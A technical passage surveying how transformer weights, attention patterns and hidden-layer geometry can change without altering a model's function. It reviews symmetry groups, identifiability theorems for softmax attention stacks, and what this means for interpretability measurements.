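The matrices $A$ that still work are those that commute with every rotation, $A R_n = R_n A$. Within each plane, such a matrix can rotate the vectors by any angle and scale them by any factor, but it can't mix planes. This leaves two free dimensions for each of the $d_h/2$ planes, or $d_h$ in total. When $d_h = 64$, the query-key freedom drops from 4,096 dimensions to 64. Yao and colleagues derive the same result and add that more freedom remains if two planes rotate at the same speed.

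RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices. In gpt-oss-120b, which uses rotary encoding and eight groups per layer, each attention layer has $8 \times (64 + 4{,}096) = 33{,}280$ free dimensions. If its 64 heads had separate keys and values and no rotary encoding, the count would be 524,288. With RoPE, shifting the key bias also no longer leaves the function unchanged, because the rotation makes the shift's effect on a score depend on the key's position.

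### Feed-forward units and the residual stream

The nonlinear function $g$ in a feed-forward block determines which weight changes, besides reordering the neurons, leave the block's output the same. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies $g(cz) = c\,g(z)$ for any positive $c$, so multiplying a neuron's input weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ preserves the output. This gives one free dimension per neuron. With tanh, flipping the signs of both sets of weights has no effect. The smoother functions in most language models allow neither change. Many recent models use a block called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities, only one of which passes through a nonlinearity. The weights that produce the other quantity can still be multiplied by a nonzero constant if the output weights are divided by it.

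*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) gives the changes to the attention matrices that keep the model's function the same when the residual stream is rotated by $U$. The query, key and value matrices must undo $U$ before applying their original weights, and the output matrix must apply $U$ to its result. Each block adds its result to the existing vector, so the same rotation must be used from the embedding matrix to the unembedding matrix.

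Without normalization, any invertible matrix could take the place of $U$. Normalization rules out most of them, because it divides the vector by its magnitude, and a general linear map changes the magnitudes of different vectors by different factors. What remains depends on the kind of normalization:

- RMSNorm only divides by the magnitude, so all rotations and reflections work. Enlarging the whole stream by one factor works too, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
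- LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Rotations must therefore leave the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ in place.

In both cases, one first has to move the learned multipliers that usually follow into the next matrices, which doesn't change the function either.

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, also a single-author preprint, adds up the free dimensions of the attention heads and of the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 1,179,648 of the first and 293,761 of the second, which together equal about 1.3% of its weights. His figure for LLaMA 65B is 201 million, but this ignores the model's rotary encoding. With it, the count falls to about 118 million, or 0.2% of the weights. He presents the changes as those he has established and allows that there may be more. The percentages are small, but they count directions and don't measure how far the weights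 can move. The entries of $A$ can be as large as one likes, so a few free dimensions are enough to change the angles between a head's queries almost arbitrarily.

### Changes that depend on the particular weights

The changes so far work for any weights, but others preserve the function only when the weights have special values. If a ReLU neuron receives a negative input for every text, it always outputs zero, so its output weights can be anything. If two neurons have the same input weights, we can add any vector to the output weights of the first and subtract it from those of the second. Similarly, if two attention heads have identical scores, we can move part of the value-output product from one to the other. If a head's output matrix is zero, its attention scores can be anything.

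In the network $f(x) = abx$ from the opening section, we can turn any pair $(a, b)$ with $ab = 6$ into any other by multiplying $a$ by a nonzero constant and dividing $b$ by the same constant. The pairs $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ also all compute the same function, the zero function, but this rescaling can't turn any of them into another.

Still other changes preserve the outputs only on the inputs that a researcher has tested. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a feed-forward block with more neurons than tested inputs. A researcher can choose as many neurons as there are inputs and alter any one of the others. If the chosen neurons respond to the inputs in linearly independent ways, adjusting their output weights can exactly compensate for the alteration on every tested input. The output will generally differ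 on other inputs. Each token position counts as an input to the block, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so a few pages of test text contain too many inputs for this construction.

### Whether the list is complete

Showing that the function determines a property of the weights requires checking every change to the weights that preserves the function, including changes nobody has listed. Mathematicians therefore try to prove that a list of these changes is complete, usually allowing exceptions because of cases like $ab = 0$. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) call a group of changes maximal if, outside a negligible set of exceptions, it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function. A randomly drawn setting has probability zero of being in this set.

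The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports complete lists of the weight changes that preserve the function for several simple architectures. For feed-forward networks with tanh, the only such changes are reordering neurons and flipping signs, under known conditions. For two-layer ReLU networks, they are reordering and rescaling, unless two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have further "hidden" changes, and proofs of completeness cover only part of the weight space. In experiments that the survey cites, wider networks were less likely to have hidden changes, and deeper networks were more likely to have them.

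For attention, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gave the first complete list, which covers layers without rotary encoding. It consists of the head permutations and the invertible changes $A$ and $B$. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved the corresponding result for RoPE, with the smaller set of matrices $A$. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

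- The query, key, value and output matrices of every head have the full rank $d_h$.
- Each head's score matrices are nonzero at every distance between tokens, and no two heads have the same ones at all distances.

The central step of the proof shows that heads with different scores can't cancel one another out on every input, so if two layers compute the same function, their heads must match one to one.

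These theorems concern one attention layer that receives arbitrary sequences of vectors and whose output is visible. Inside a language model, the layer receives only what earlier layers produce, and an observer sees only the final probabilities. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* acknowledges that nobody has fully characterized which weights are equivalent across the layers of a deep model. The exceptions to the theorems have zero probability when weights are drawn at random, but training doesn't draw weights at random, so trained models could still be exceptions. One departure from randomness is that GPT-2 Small's final activations leave some dimensions effectively unused.

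### Which measurements describe the function

Even if the list of function-preserving changes is incomplete, it is enough to rule out some claims. Yao and colleagues argue that a statement about the model must hold for every set of weights these changes can produce. Otherwise it describes only one particular set of weights.

Angles between query vectors fail this test, as the example with 90 and 45 degrees shows. They also fail it under RoPE. The allowed changes preserve angles within a single plane, but real heads have many planes, and stretching one plane more than another changes the angle between vectors with components in both. The query-key change does not affect angles in the residual stream, because it takes place after the head has read the stream.

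The audit by Yao and colleagues extends the ordering in the earlier table to more quantities, each listed with the largest group of changes that leaves it intact:

| Changes that leave the quantity intact | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Exact rank; span; how many dimensions two subspaces share; canonical correlations between two sets of activations |
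| Rotation, uniform rescaling and shift | Angles between directions; main directions of variation; effective rank; nearest neighbours; the similarity score CKA |
| Rotation and shift | Distances; the size of an intervention; the reconstruction error of a learned feature dictionary |
| Reordering and sign flips of learned features | The sparsity penalty used to train such a dictionary |

Without rotary encoding, only the quantities in the first row are independent of the choice of $A$ for queries and keys. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the known changes are rotations and a uniform rescaling, which also preserve the quantities in the second row. With LayerNorm, one must subtract the average of the coordinates before measuring angles, because that average doesn't affect any later block and could take any value.

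KeyDiff, a method for saving memory when a model processes long texts, illustrates the practical side. It discards stored keys that have a high cosine similarity to other keys of the same head. Two copies of a model with identical outputs could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works. They object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, which the attention computation doesn't depend on. They propose a replacement that measures how much the scores would change, on average, if one key took the place of another:

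$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[q q^\top]\, (k_1 - k_2)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[q q^\top]$ is the average of $q q^\top$ over the queries that occur. If the two queries in the example are equally frequent, the squared distance between the two keys is 1 in both versions, but the cosine between them is about 0.71 in one and 0 in the other.

The steps of a single analysis can also depend on different geometric properties. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues of a "refusal direction", a vector connected with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. In one intervention, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along the vector, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims. When a conclusion rests on several such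 steps, it is generally only as independent of the coordinates as the step that depends on them most.

### Gradients can rank components in any order

Researchers also use gradients to decide which components matter. Gradients measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in the weights. Researchers often rank attention heads by the size of their gradients and remove the lowest-ranked ones. In the preprint *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that changing the weights can put the heads in any order without changing the function the model computes.

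Suppose that one divides a head's query matrix by $c$ and multiplies its key matrix by $c$. The gradient for the query matrix grows by a factor of $c$, since the same small step is now a larger proportion of the weights, and the gradient for the key matrix shrinks by the same factor. If the squared sizes of the two gradients were $a$ and $b$, the combined score $S$ becomes

$$S(c)^2 = a c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

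Rescaling can raise a head's score without limit. Heads can therefore be put in any order by leaving the head meant to rank lowest unchanged, rescaling the next until its score is higher, and continuing upwards. The proof requires only that both gradients are nonzero and that each head can be rescaled independently. In models where heads share keys, the proof applies to groups of heads.

Kim compared head rankings before and after rescaling in 66 tests on models trained for standard language-understanding tasks. The predictions stayed the same, but the two top-three lists typically had only one head in common. Kim also pruned two equivalent copies of an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The pruning lists for the two copies differed in four of 22 heads. After pruning, one copy was right 50.92% of the time, about as good as guessing, and the other 94.84%. This was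 the largest gap among 14 such tests, so it doesn't show the usual effect.

Rescaling also occurs outside such tests. Some model compression tools rebalance the weights of adjacent layers before rounding them, so a gradient ranking computed afterwards depends on that step. Gradients with respect to the input avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the model computes. Researchers can also bring each pair of matrices to a common scale before measuring, or remove each head in turn and record how the outputs change.

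### Whether training favours some coordinates

However, researchers study the model that training produced, not a randomly chosen member of the set of equivalent models, and training may favour some coordinates over others. Interpretability researchers call a set of coordinate axes with special significance a privileged basis. The nonlinear function $g$ gives the neurons such a basis by design. In the residual stream and inside attention heads, any preference among equivalent bases must come from training.

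When gradient descent with very small steps trains the network $f(x) = abx$ to compute $6x$, the quantity $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Zhao and colleagues connect such conserved quantities with changes to the weights that preserve the function. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal and positive, both end up at $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Someone who knows how the training began can therefore rule out the weights $(1, 6)$, even though they also compute $6x$.

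Trained transformers show some signs of this balance. In eight public models, Kim found that the scales needed to balance the paired matrices lay between 0.837 and 1.077. He takes the inexact balance as evidence that the scale is arbitrary in practice. But any positive scale would preserve the function, so the narrow range suggests that training keeps the weights near a particular one.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects whether equivalent models train alike. Plain gradient descent treats rotated copies of a model alike. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied why individual coordinates of the residual stream have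 special significance in trained models, even though the architecture gives them none. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors and tentatively identified Adam as the cause. The formula for the gradients implies that rescaled copies diverge even without Adam. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimizer treats all equivalent versions of a transformer alike.

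However, separate training runs don't settle on the same basis. Tran and colleagues reset the first attention layer of small text and image models and retrained it from different random starting points. Averaging the weights of two such models gave worse results than either model alone. Matching up the heads before averaging closed only part of this gap. Also rotating the bases inside the matched heads reduced the gap to between 10% and 16% of its original size, and allowing general invertible changes reduced it to between 7% and 12%. The separately trained heads had evidently learned similar computations in different coordinates.

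Most of the improvement from changing bases came from rotations, which preserve angles. This fits the idea that training limits how unevenly a head's space gets stretched, even though it doesn't fix the axes. If so, angles between queries could be fairly stable across training runs despite failing the test of Yao and colleagues. The evidence is indirect and comes from small models in which only one layer varied. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model. They say researchers rarely check whether it recurs across random starting points and training runs, and they ask those who want to claim more to do so.

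## What behaviour fixes inside attention layers

Query and key vectors can change a great deal while a model's outputs stay the same. The scores they produce are more tightly constrained, and are what most people want to know about, because they determine which tokens a head draws on. An observer might try to infer either the attention pattern on a particular text, meaning the proportions $a_{ij}$, or the matrices that generate the patterns for all texts. A head's output on one long text usually doesn't determine its pattern on that text, but its outputs on many short, well-chosen inputs can determine the score matrix, and therefore the pattern for every text.

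### Many patterns, one output

At each position, an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one per token. Suppose a text of four tokens has the value vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The head outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$ whether it divides its attention equally between the first two tokens or between the last two. Softmax never gives a proportion of exactly zero, but the proportions $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4)$ also both give $(0.5, 0.5)$. Later layers receive the average and not the proportions, so the rest of the computation is the same in each case.

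Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens whenever a text is long enough. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, a change to the proportions doesn't affect the output if it preserves the $d_v$ coordinates of the average and keeps the sum of the proportions at one. These are $d_v + 1$ linear conditions on $n$ numbers, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change remain. Softmax makes every proportion positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid pattern. In the example, $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$, and the one direction is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. If there were only three tokens and their value vectors formed a triangle, any change to the proportions would change the average.

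In many models, each attention head's value vectors have length 64. The output of such a head can determine its attention pattern uniquely for up to 65 tokens, but with 1,000 tokens the pattern can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output.

A researcher with access to the activations can read off the actual attention pattern, but for a long text, there are always other patterns that would have produced the same prediction. This weakens the common practice of explaining a prediction by pointing to the words with the largest proportions of attention, because such an explanation suggests that the prediction would have been different if the head had attended to other words.

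### Could the head have produced the alternative?

Brunner and colleagues treated the proportions at each position as numbers that can be set freely. A transformer computes them from queries and keys, so Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that an alternative pattern should count only if some queries and keys can generate it. If the queries and keys have length $d_k$, the table of scores for all pairs of positions has rank at most $d_k$. This limit excludes no pattern for a single position, but an alternative for the whole text has to satisfy it at all positions together.

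Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that alternatives still exist when the raw scores are used without softmax. With softmax, they found that patterns can still be non-unique, and that uniqueness depends heavily on $d_k$, the length of the queries and keys. A rough count of dimensions supports this. For a text of 500 tokens in an unmasked model of width 512, with queries, keys and values of length 64, the patterns that a head can generate form a family of $64 \times (999 - 64) = 59{,}840$ dimensions. Fixing the head's outputs at all positions imposes $500 \times 64 = 32{,}000$ conditions, few enough to allow many alternatives. With queries and keys of length 32, the family has only 30,944 dimensions, fewer than the number of conditions, so one would expect an alternative only by coincidence.

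Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two designs. The first uses shorter keys. The second makes each head's value vectors as long as the model is wide and adds up the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. The attention pattern is then unique for texts up to about the model's width in tokens, if the value vectors are linearly independent. They report no loss of performance with their designs on ten text-classification datasets, but the models were small. The second design also requires more weights in every head because its value vectors are longer.

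### Projected patterns

Another response is to keep the ordinary design and replace all the patterns that give the same output with one standard set of numbers. Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes every component of the pattern that doesn't affect the output. In the four-token example, both $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4)$ become $(1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 0)$. These numbers still give $(0.5, 0.5)$, but they add up to only two thirds.

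The choice between raw and effective attention affects conclusions about real models. In BERT, an older Google language model whose attention heads use vectors of length 64, Brunner and colleagues found that the two were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less correlated as texts grew towards 128 tokens. An earlier study found that heads in BERT's middle layers put much of their attention on the token that separates sentences, and suggested that this attention does nothing. The peak on that token disappears in the effective attention, which supports that interpretation.

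Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, objected that effective attention can contain negative numbers and need not add up to one, which makes it hard to read as a division of attention. Their "efficient attention" removes only those components that affect neither the output nor the sum. The result can still be negative, although they offer a proof that it cannot. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 3, and the head gives them the proportions 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Removing those components changes the proportions to about 0.703, 0.426 and −0.129 and leaves the output at 0.04.

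They took altered attention patterns that had left predictions unchanged in earlier work, and found that these had the same projection as the original patterns, within numerical precision. When they replaced one projected pattern with another, the predictions changed. From this they argue that attention can explain predictions and that the formal argument against it fails. But for given value vectors, the projected pattern contains exactly the same information as the head's output, so replacing one amounts to replacing the other. The experiment therefore shows that the head's output matters, which nobody had denied, but not that the original pattern does.

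The four-token example also shows how much the projected pattern depends on the projection rule. Efficient attention turns both patterns into $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, whereas effective attention gives the third token twice the weight of the first and the fourth token none. We can't tell from the head's output which better describes where the head attended.

### Finding the matrices with two-token inputs

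An observer who can choose the inputs has a much better chance of recovering the matrices. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head that takes any sequence of vectors and returns one number, computed at the last token. The head's behaviour depends on a score matrix $W$, the product of the query and key matrices, and on a vector $v$ that turns each token into a value.

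In the simplest case the tokens, $W$ and $v$ are all plain numbers. Given the single token 1, the head has nothing else to attend to and returns $v$. Suppose it returns 3, so $v = 3$. The observer then enters the sequence 2, 1. The last token's scores for the two tokens are $2W$ and $W$, so softmax gives the first token a proportion $\sigma(W) = 1/(1 + e^{-W})$ of the attention, and the output is $3 + 3\sigma(W)$. If the head returns 5.19, then $\sigma(W)$ is about 0.73 and $W$ is about 1.

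For tokens with $d$ coordinates, the same procedure needs $d$ inputs of length one to find $v$ and $d^2$ inputs of length two to find $W$. It works unless $v = 0$, in which case the head always returns zero. The ambiguity about patterns on long texts therefore comes from looking at one output at a time, because an observer who knows $W$ can calculate the pattern for a text of any length.

The calculation inverts the function $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is nearly flat for large scores, a tiny error in the output there becomes a large error in $W$. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling the inputs to keep the scores small. The output error they can tolerate is then proportional to $1/d$ and to the inverse square of a known bound on the size of $W$, so a bound ten times larger requires outputs a hundred times more accurate.

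### Stacks of attention layers

With several layers, the observer no longer sees what the later layers receive. The obvious redundancies also grow. Let $A_i$ be the product of the query and key matrices in layer $i$, and $V_i$ the product of its value and output matrices. In a stack of attention layers and nothing else, the second layer receives averages of the vectors $x_j V_1$. It computes the score of two such averages, $pV_1$ and $qV_1$, as $p\,V_1 A_2 V_1^\top q^\top$. The function therefore depends on $A_2$ only through the combination $M_2 = V_1 A_2 V_1^\top$. In general it depends on the weights only through

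$$M_i = P_{i-1} A_i P_{i-1}^\top, \qquad L = P_D, \qquad \text{where } P_0 = I, \quad P_i = V_1 V_2 \cdots V_i$$

and $D$ is the number of layers. Konda calls the $M_i$ effective score matrices. They express each layer's scores in terms of the original input coordinates, and $L$ combines all the value matrices. The remaining question is whether different effective matrices can produce the same function.

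In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) first answered the question of how far behaviour fixes the weights for a simplified attention that uses the raw scores without softmax. Such a network computes polynomials, so they could use algebraic geometry. For almost all weights, they found only one further freedom, which is to multiply a layer's scores by a constant and divide its values by a matching constant. Softmax removes this freedom because it turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. Doubling the scores changes these proportions unevenly, so dividing the values by a constant can't cancel the change.

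For a single layer with softmax, Henry and colleagues proved that the function determines the score matrix and the value matrix, unless the value matrix is zero. They conjectured that the effective matrices are also unique for almost all deeper stacks. They tested this on two-layer networks of widths 3 to 10 by counting the independent directions in which the weights could change the function, and the counts matched the conjecture in every case. This test would detect any remaining continuous freedom, but not a second, isolated set of matrices with the same function.

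In October 2026, Konda proved the conjectured uniqueness for softmax and for every other known normalizer that is real-analytic (a power series describes it around each point) and doesn't treat positive and negative scores alike. The normalizer is the function applied to the scores before dividing by their sum. In softmax it is the exponential. The theorem requires that $L$ is not zero and that no effective score matrix is skew-symmetric ($M_i^\top = -M_i$). Only exceptional weights violate these conditions. For all others, the function that a softmax stack computes determines $L$ and every $M_i$ exactly. No other matrices produce the same function, even matrices that violate the conditions.

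### How each layer leaves its trace

The proof works by making the tokens nearly equal. If all tokens are the same vector $m$, every average is $m$ too, whatever the scores, and the network returns $mL$. This gives $L$. The observer then separates two tokens slightly, to $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$. One softmax layer with score matrix $M$ and no change to the values turns them into two new vectors. Their mean is

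$$m + \varepsilon^2 (m M z^\top)\, z + \dots$$

and each differs from that mean by

$$\pm\,\varepsilon^3 (z M z^\top)\, z + \dots$$

The first layer moves the mean by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which reveals $M_1$. It also shrinks the difference between the tokens from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer starts from this smaller difference, so it moves the mean only at order $(\varepsilon^3)^2 = \varepsilon^6$. The third layer moves it at order $\varepsilon^{18}$ and the fourth at order $\varepsilon^{54}$. Because these effects have different orders, the observer can recover the layers one by one. She finds $M_1$, calculates the first layer's exact effect and subtracts it. The largest remaining term then comes from the second layer.

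If the tokens are the numbers 1.1 and 0.9 and all the score matrices equal 1, the first layer moves the mean by about 0.01, the second by about $10^{-6}$, the third by about $10^{-18}$ and the fourth by about $10^{-54}$. Double-precision numbers near 1 are spaced about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ apart, so rounding erases the contributions of the third and fourth layers.

Konda states the same fact using derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, taken at zero input. To identify the last score matrix, the observer needs derivatives up to order 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four. Each of these is one more than the corresponding spread order (2, 6, 18 and 54), because the leading term also contains one factor of $m$. In a four-layer stack, all derivatives up to order 54 are the same for every choice of the last score matrix, and estimating a derivative of order 55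 from rounded outputs is hopeless in practice.

These orders apply to small inputs, but an observer can also use large ones. If the two tokens in the numerical example are 3 and −1, the first layer turns them into about 3.00 and −0.93. The difference between them hardly shrinks, so the second layer still receives two clearly different tokens. The derivative orders therefore rule out one method of recovery, but they don't establish how well a good choice of large inputs would work.

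Small queries and keys create a similar problem for any fixed set of inputs. In Konda's three-layer network with 96 weights, for example, a double-precision calculation missed 12 of the 52 directions that change the function. All 12 come from the last layer. When all the query and key matrices are small, halving them divides the effect of a small weight change by about 2 in the first layer, about 32 in the second and about 131,000 in the third. Konda could detect all 12 directions with 120-digit arithmetic.

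### A layer that hides the layers after it

In the exceptional cases, more precision doesn't help. If a layer makes all tokens equal for every input, each later layer averages identical vectors. The average is the same whatever that layer's scores are, so only its value matrix affects the result. The simplest layer that makes all tokens equal has a score matrix of zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and gives every position the same average.

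With two tokens, a layer can do this while paying close attention to content. Take the skew-symmetric score matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the tokens $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first token has a score of 0 for itself and −2 for the second token, so it puts 88% of its attention on itself. The second token has a score of 2 for the first and 0 for itself, so it also puts 88% on the first. Both positions receive $(1, 0.76)$. The same agreement occurs for every pair of tokens, although the shared vector depends on the pair and on $M$. The layer's own score matrix is therefore identifiable, and only the later ones disappear from view.

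Konda's example is a stack of three layers that processes two tokens, where the second layer's effective score matrix is skew-symmetric, the first layer's is not, and $L$ is not zero. The function determines $L$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ but does not constrain $M_3$. If a developer claimed that the last layer ignores content and attends equally to everything, which would mean $M_3 = 0$, no behavioural test of this network could confirm or refute the claim. A researcher who could intervene would test it by overwriting the last layer's input with two different vectors and comparing the outputs.

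Exact collapse requires special weights, so approximate collapse is a more realistic worry, at least for stacks of pure attention. Konda cites a proof by Dong and colleagues that tokens in such stacks become alike extremely fast as depth increases, and notes that skip connections can counteract this.

Konda's networks have no skip connections, which is a large qualification because every current language model has them. They form the residual stream, which carries differences between tokens directly to later layers. Konda's networks also have no feed-forward blocks, only one head per layer, and no mask, so each token can attend to later ones, which a language model's mask prevents. The observer can enter any vectors, whereas the user of a language model can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Within these limits, the single-author preprint proves that a network's behaviour can leave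 a layer's attention scores completely undetermined, but nobody has shown that this happens in a language model.

### Several heads at once

With several heads, the observer sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that this makes full recovery impossible in general, because if two heads have identical scores, one can shift part of a value vector from one head to the other without changing the sum.

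Kim and Kim (2026) report in an August preprint, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, that this is the only obstacle apart from the order of the heads. They merge all heads that share a score matrix by adding their value vectors, then discard any merged head whose sum is zero. The remaining heads can be identified from a single output number at the last token of each sequence, and sequences of three tokens are enough. The earlier complete list of function-preserving changes for such a layer relied on seeing the outputs at all positions, for sequences of every length.

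Their recovery method uses longer inputs. The observer enters one unusual token followed by $m$ copies of an ordinary one. The copies dilute each head's attention to the unusual token, at a rate that depends on the head. If a head prefers the unusual token to a single copy by a factor $r$, it gives it the proportion $r/(m + r)$. For $H$ heads, the output changes, relative to the output for the ordinary token alone, by

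$$R(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\,\frac{r_h}{m + r_h}$$

where $c_h$ is the difference that the unusual token makes to the value in head $h$. Suppose that there are two heads, with $r = 1$ and $r = 9$, and that both have $c = 1$. With one copy the change is $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$, and with nine copies it is $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. In general, $2H$ such readings determine all the pairs $(r_h, c_h)$, but not which pair belongs to which head. To match heads between different unusual tokens, the observer also tests sums of the chosen directions, since the logarithms of the $r_h$ add up correctly only within the same head.

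When the number of heads is known, the method uses $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ inputs of at most $2H + 1$ tokens. For $H = 8$ heads and width $d = 128$, that is 524,273 inputs for 132,096 unknown numbers. Kim and Kim ran it on 100 random models of this size with outputs accurate to 180 digits, and it recovered every head with an error below $10^{-100}$.

Recovering the weights is much harder at ordinary precision. When only the outputs were rounded to double precision and everything else was done at high precision, the method achieved an error below 0.01 for 99 of 100 models with width 3 and two heads. With four heads it did so for one model in 100, and with eight heads for none. The error in the recovered weights was always roughly proportional to the error in the outputs, but the ratio varied between cases by more than eight orders of magnitude. Heads with similar score matrices contribute nearly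 identical fractions to $R(m)$, so separating them takes very accurate readings. A better method might tolerate more rounding, so these failures don't prove that recovery at this precision is impossible.

Both query papers extend their results to one layer of attention followed by a ReLU feed-forward block without constant terms. Changing the sign of every input token leaves the attention pattern the same and reverses the vector that enters the feed-forward block. Since $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$, subtracting the two outputs leaves only the attention part. This method relies on ReLU and on the absence of constant terms. Kim and Kim can then also construct a feed-forward part with the same outputs, under further conditions, though it is not necessarily the original one.

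Choosing the inputs makes a great difference. *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (Chen and Li, 2024) studies an observer who receives random examples instead. According to Kim and Kim, the running time of its algorithm grows as a power of the width and the sequence length, and the exponent can grow with the cube of the number of heads. The algorithm also aims only to approximate the layer's outputs.

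### Which design choices create blind spots

Smaller attention heads make attention patterns harder to determine but score matrices easier. Short value vectors leave the patterns ambiguous on all but short texts, while short queries and keys limit the rank of the score matrix, so it takes fewer measurements to determine. For a model of width $d$ and a score matrix of rank at most $r$, Bhattamishra and colleagues need a number of inputs proportional to $rd$ instead of $d^2$. With a width of 4,096 and heads of length 128, $rd$ is 32 times smaller than $d^2$.

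Longer sequences likewise make individual patterns harder to infer, but they can make the score matrices easier to infer. A skew-symmetric score matrix always makes two tokens equal, but softmax can keep three tokens distinct if they don't lie on a line. Konda uses this to show that, with two softmax layers, at least three tokens and nonzero $L$, the function determines both effective score matrices unless the first is zero.

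The choice of normalizer can also create ambiguities that softmax avoids. Omitting the normalizer, as in the simplified attention of Henry and colleagues, makes the scale of the scores arbitrary. A normalizer that treats positive and negative scores alike, such as $e^{s^2}$, makes the sign of each score matrix unidentifiable. With $e^{s^2}$ and only two tokens, a first layer with a skew-symmetric score matrix leaves the mean of the tokens unchanged. If the second layer averages uniformly, the output then does not depend on the size of the first layer's scores.

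For typical weights, the effective matrices in a softmax stack remain identifiable as layers are added, but the later ones become harder to measure. More layers also allow more combinations of exceptional weights. With at least three layers and at least three tokens, it is still unknown which matrices remain identifiable when some of the earlier ones are skew-symmetric and others are not.

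## Hidden-layer geometry when the function stays the same

An observer who can choose the inputs can often determine an attention layer's score matrices, but the activations of a feed-forward hidden layer are much harder to determine. Even someone who knows a network's function exactly may be unable to infer which inputs have similar hidden activations. This matters because researchers often compare these similarities to argue that two networks, or a network and a brain, compute in the same way.

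### Reading a similarity matrix

A network with two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. For the inputs −1, 1 and 2, its hidden activations are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. With these as the columns of $H$, the representational similarity matrix is

$$H^\top H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

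The entry for the inputs 1 and 2 is 2, while the entries that pair −1 with 1 or 2 are 0. The network gives −1 and 1 the same output, but their hidden activations are perpendicular.

To compare two networks, researchers run both on the same inputs and usually correlate the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices. A correlation near 1 means that pairs of inputs that are relatively similar in one network are relatively similar in the other.

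The similarity matrix is also a sum with one term per neuron. If $v_j$ lists neuron $j$'s activations on all the inputs, then $H^\top H = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top$. Here the first neuron's list is $(0,1,2)$, which produces the lower-right block, and the second neuron's list is $(1,0,0)$, which produces the 1 in the upper-left corner. The sum doesn't include the readout weights, which determine how each neuron contributes to the output, so the function and the similarity matrix can vary separately.

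### Linear networks

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, $y = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden activations are $W_1 x$. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived a formula for all pairs of matrices that best fit a given training set.

Suppose a network has to return the first of two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its hidden layer can be $(x_1, kx_2)$ for any $k$, with readout weights of 1 and 0. The hidden-layer representations of the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have an inner product of $1 - k^2$. This is 1 when $k = 0$, 0 when $k = 1$ and −8 when $k = 3$, but the output stays the same. In general, the hidden layer has to preserve the input directions that the task requires. It can also carry irrelevant directions at almost any strength, as long as the readout weights can ignore or cancel them.

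Braun and colleagues illustrated how much freedom this leaves by training a network on the positions of items in a hierarchy and picking a solution whose hidden activations, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

Conversely, changing the readout weights $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed gives a different function with exactly the same hidden activations. Identical hidden geometry is therefore not evidence that two networks compute the same function unless one also knows something about their readouts.

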